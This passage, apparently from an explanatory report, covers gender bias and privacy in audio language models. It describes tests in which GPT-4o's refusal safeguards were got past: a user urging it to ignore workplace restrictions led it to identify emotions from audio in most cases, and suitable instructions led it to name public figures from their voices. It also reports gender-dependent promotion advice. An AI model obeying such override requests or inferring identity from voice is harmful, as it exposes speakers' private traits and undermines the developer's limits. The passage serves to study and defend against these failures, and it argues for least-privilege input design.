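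The attempt only partly succeeded. Qwen3-Omni still named gender correctly 99.9 percent of the time, but its log odds ratio for stereotyped choices fell only from 0.24 to 0.22. Nemotron's fell from 0.25 to 0.21. Qwen2-Audio's fell further, from 0.40 to 0.23, but its accuracy in naming gender also fell, from 81.5 to 70.4 percent, so the model may have improved partly because it recognised gender less well.

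Companies more often train models to refuse questions about a speaker's identity, gender or emotions. He and colleagues tested this safeguard in GPT-4o with recordings of 12 public figures, all published after the model's training data ended. They excluded clips whose speaker the model could identify from a transcript. With suitable instructions, the model refused at most 16.1 percent of requests about any one speaker in the remaining clips. When it answered, it identified Donald Trump in every clip, Kamala Harris in 72.1 percent and the poet Ocean Vuong in 11.5 percent.

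In another test, GPT-4o had system instructions to refuse to identify emotions in a workplace, while the user urged it to ignore such restrictions. The model refused every time when it received only a transcript, but for only 43.1 percent of the 174 recordings when it received audio.

A speaker's gender could still affect a model's other answers even if no one could bypass its refusal to identify that gender. Refusal training changes how the model responds to questions such as "Is the speaker a man or a woman?", but it need not change the audio vectors or how the model uses them when someone asks about a promotion. In a small test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o's promotion recommendations differed between men's and women's voices, even though its developer had trained it to refuse questions about gender.

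Refusals can also make a model look as if it can't recognise gender. After adversarial training, Nemotron's accuracy was 50.8 percent, which is close to chance. But the model refused to name the gender of 37.1 percent of speakers, and these refusals were counted as errors. A test of whether gender affects decisions therefore has to compare the model's decisions on matched recordings.

Refusals still help with a different risk by making it harder to use a model to identify a stranger or guess personal details from a recording.

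### Giving a model only what the task needs

The position paper *The Model Hears You* (He and colleagues, final version October 2025) argues that developers should restrict what audio models receive instead of relying on refusals. It applies the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule since the 1970s, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. For example, a document reader should not have access to the microphone by default.

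Under this principle, the developer of an audio model first asks whether the task needs sound at all. If it does, the developer tries to limit the sound to the features the task requires. The following suggestions apply the principle to the cases above and to two of He and colleagues' examples.

| Task | What the voice should contribute | Suitable input |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a spoken command | Nothing beyond the words | Transcript |
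| Scoring the content of an interview answer | Nothing beyond the words | Transcript, with checks for recognition errors |
| Translating "I am a doctor" | Nothing, if the user has stated a gender | Transcript and the user's setting |
| Answering a helpline call | Signs of distress | Transcript with a description of the tone, or the recording |
| Teaching pronunciation | Speech sounds, stress and rhythm | Recording, with the speaker's identity disguised if possible |

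He and colleagues also discuss the objection that separate restrictions for each task are needlessly complex, and that it would be simpler to train a single model to follow safety rules. They reply that their tests showed users can still bypass this training easily. Their case is stronger because refusal training also doesn't change how a speaker's voice affects the model's ordinary decisions.

He and colleagues also address the objection that images raise similar problems, since models can infer a person's identity or location from a photograph. They answer that speech is easier to filter, because a system can transcribe the words or alter pitch and formants. They add that people can turn off a camera but can't use a voice assistant without speaking.

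The claim that speech is easy to filter is convincing when a transcript replaces the audio, but much less convincing when only some of the speaker information is to be removed. Formants convey both the speaker's gender and which vowel is being spoken, and none of the methods above has removed all speaker information from an encoder without affecting speech recognition. A developer who wants to give a language model the speaker's tone but not their gender has no proven way to do so, except perhaps by describing the tone in words.

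Least privilege is easier to apply to a tool with one purpose than to a general assistant, because the same person may ask the assistant to set a timer and then call for help. The assistant could start with a transcript and use the recording only when the request seems to need it. But if it decided this from the transcript alone, it would miss a caller who says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice.
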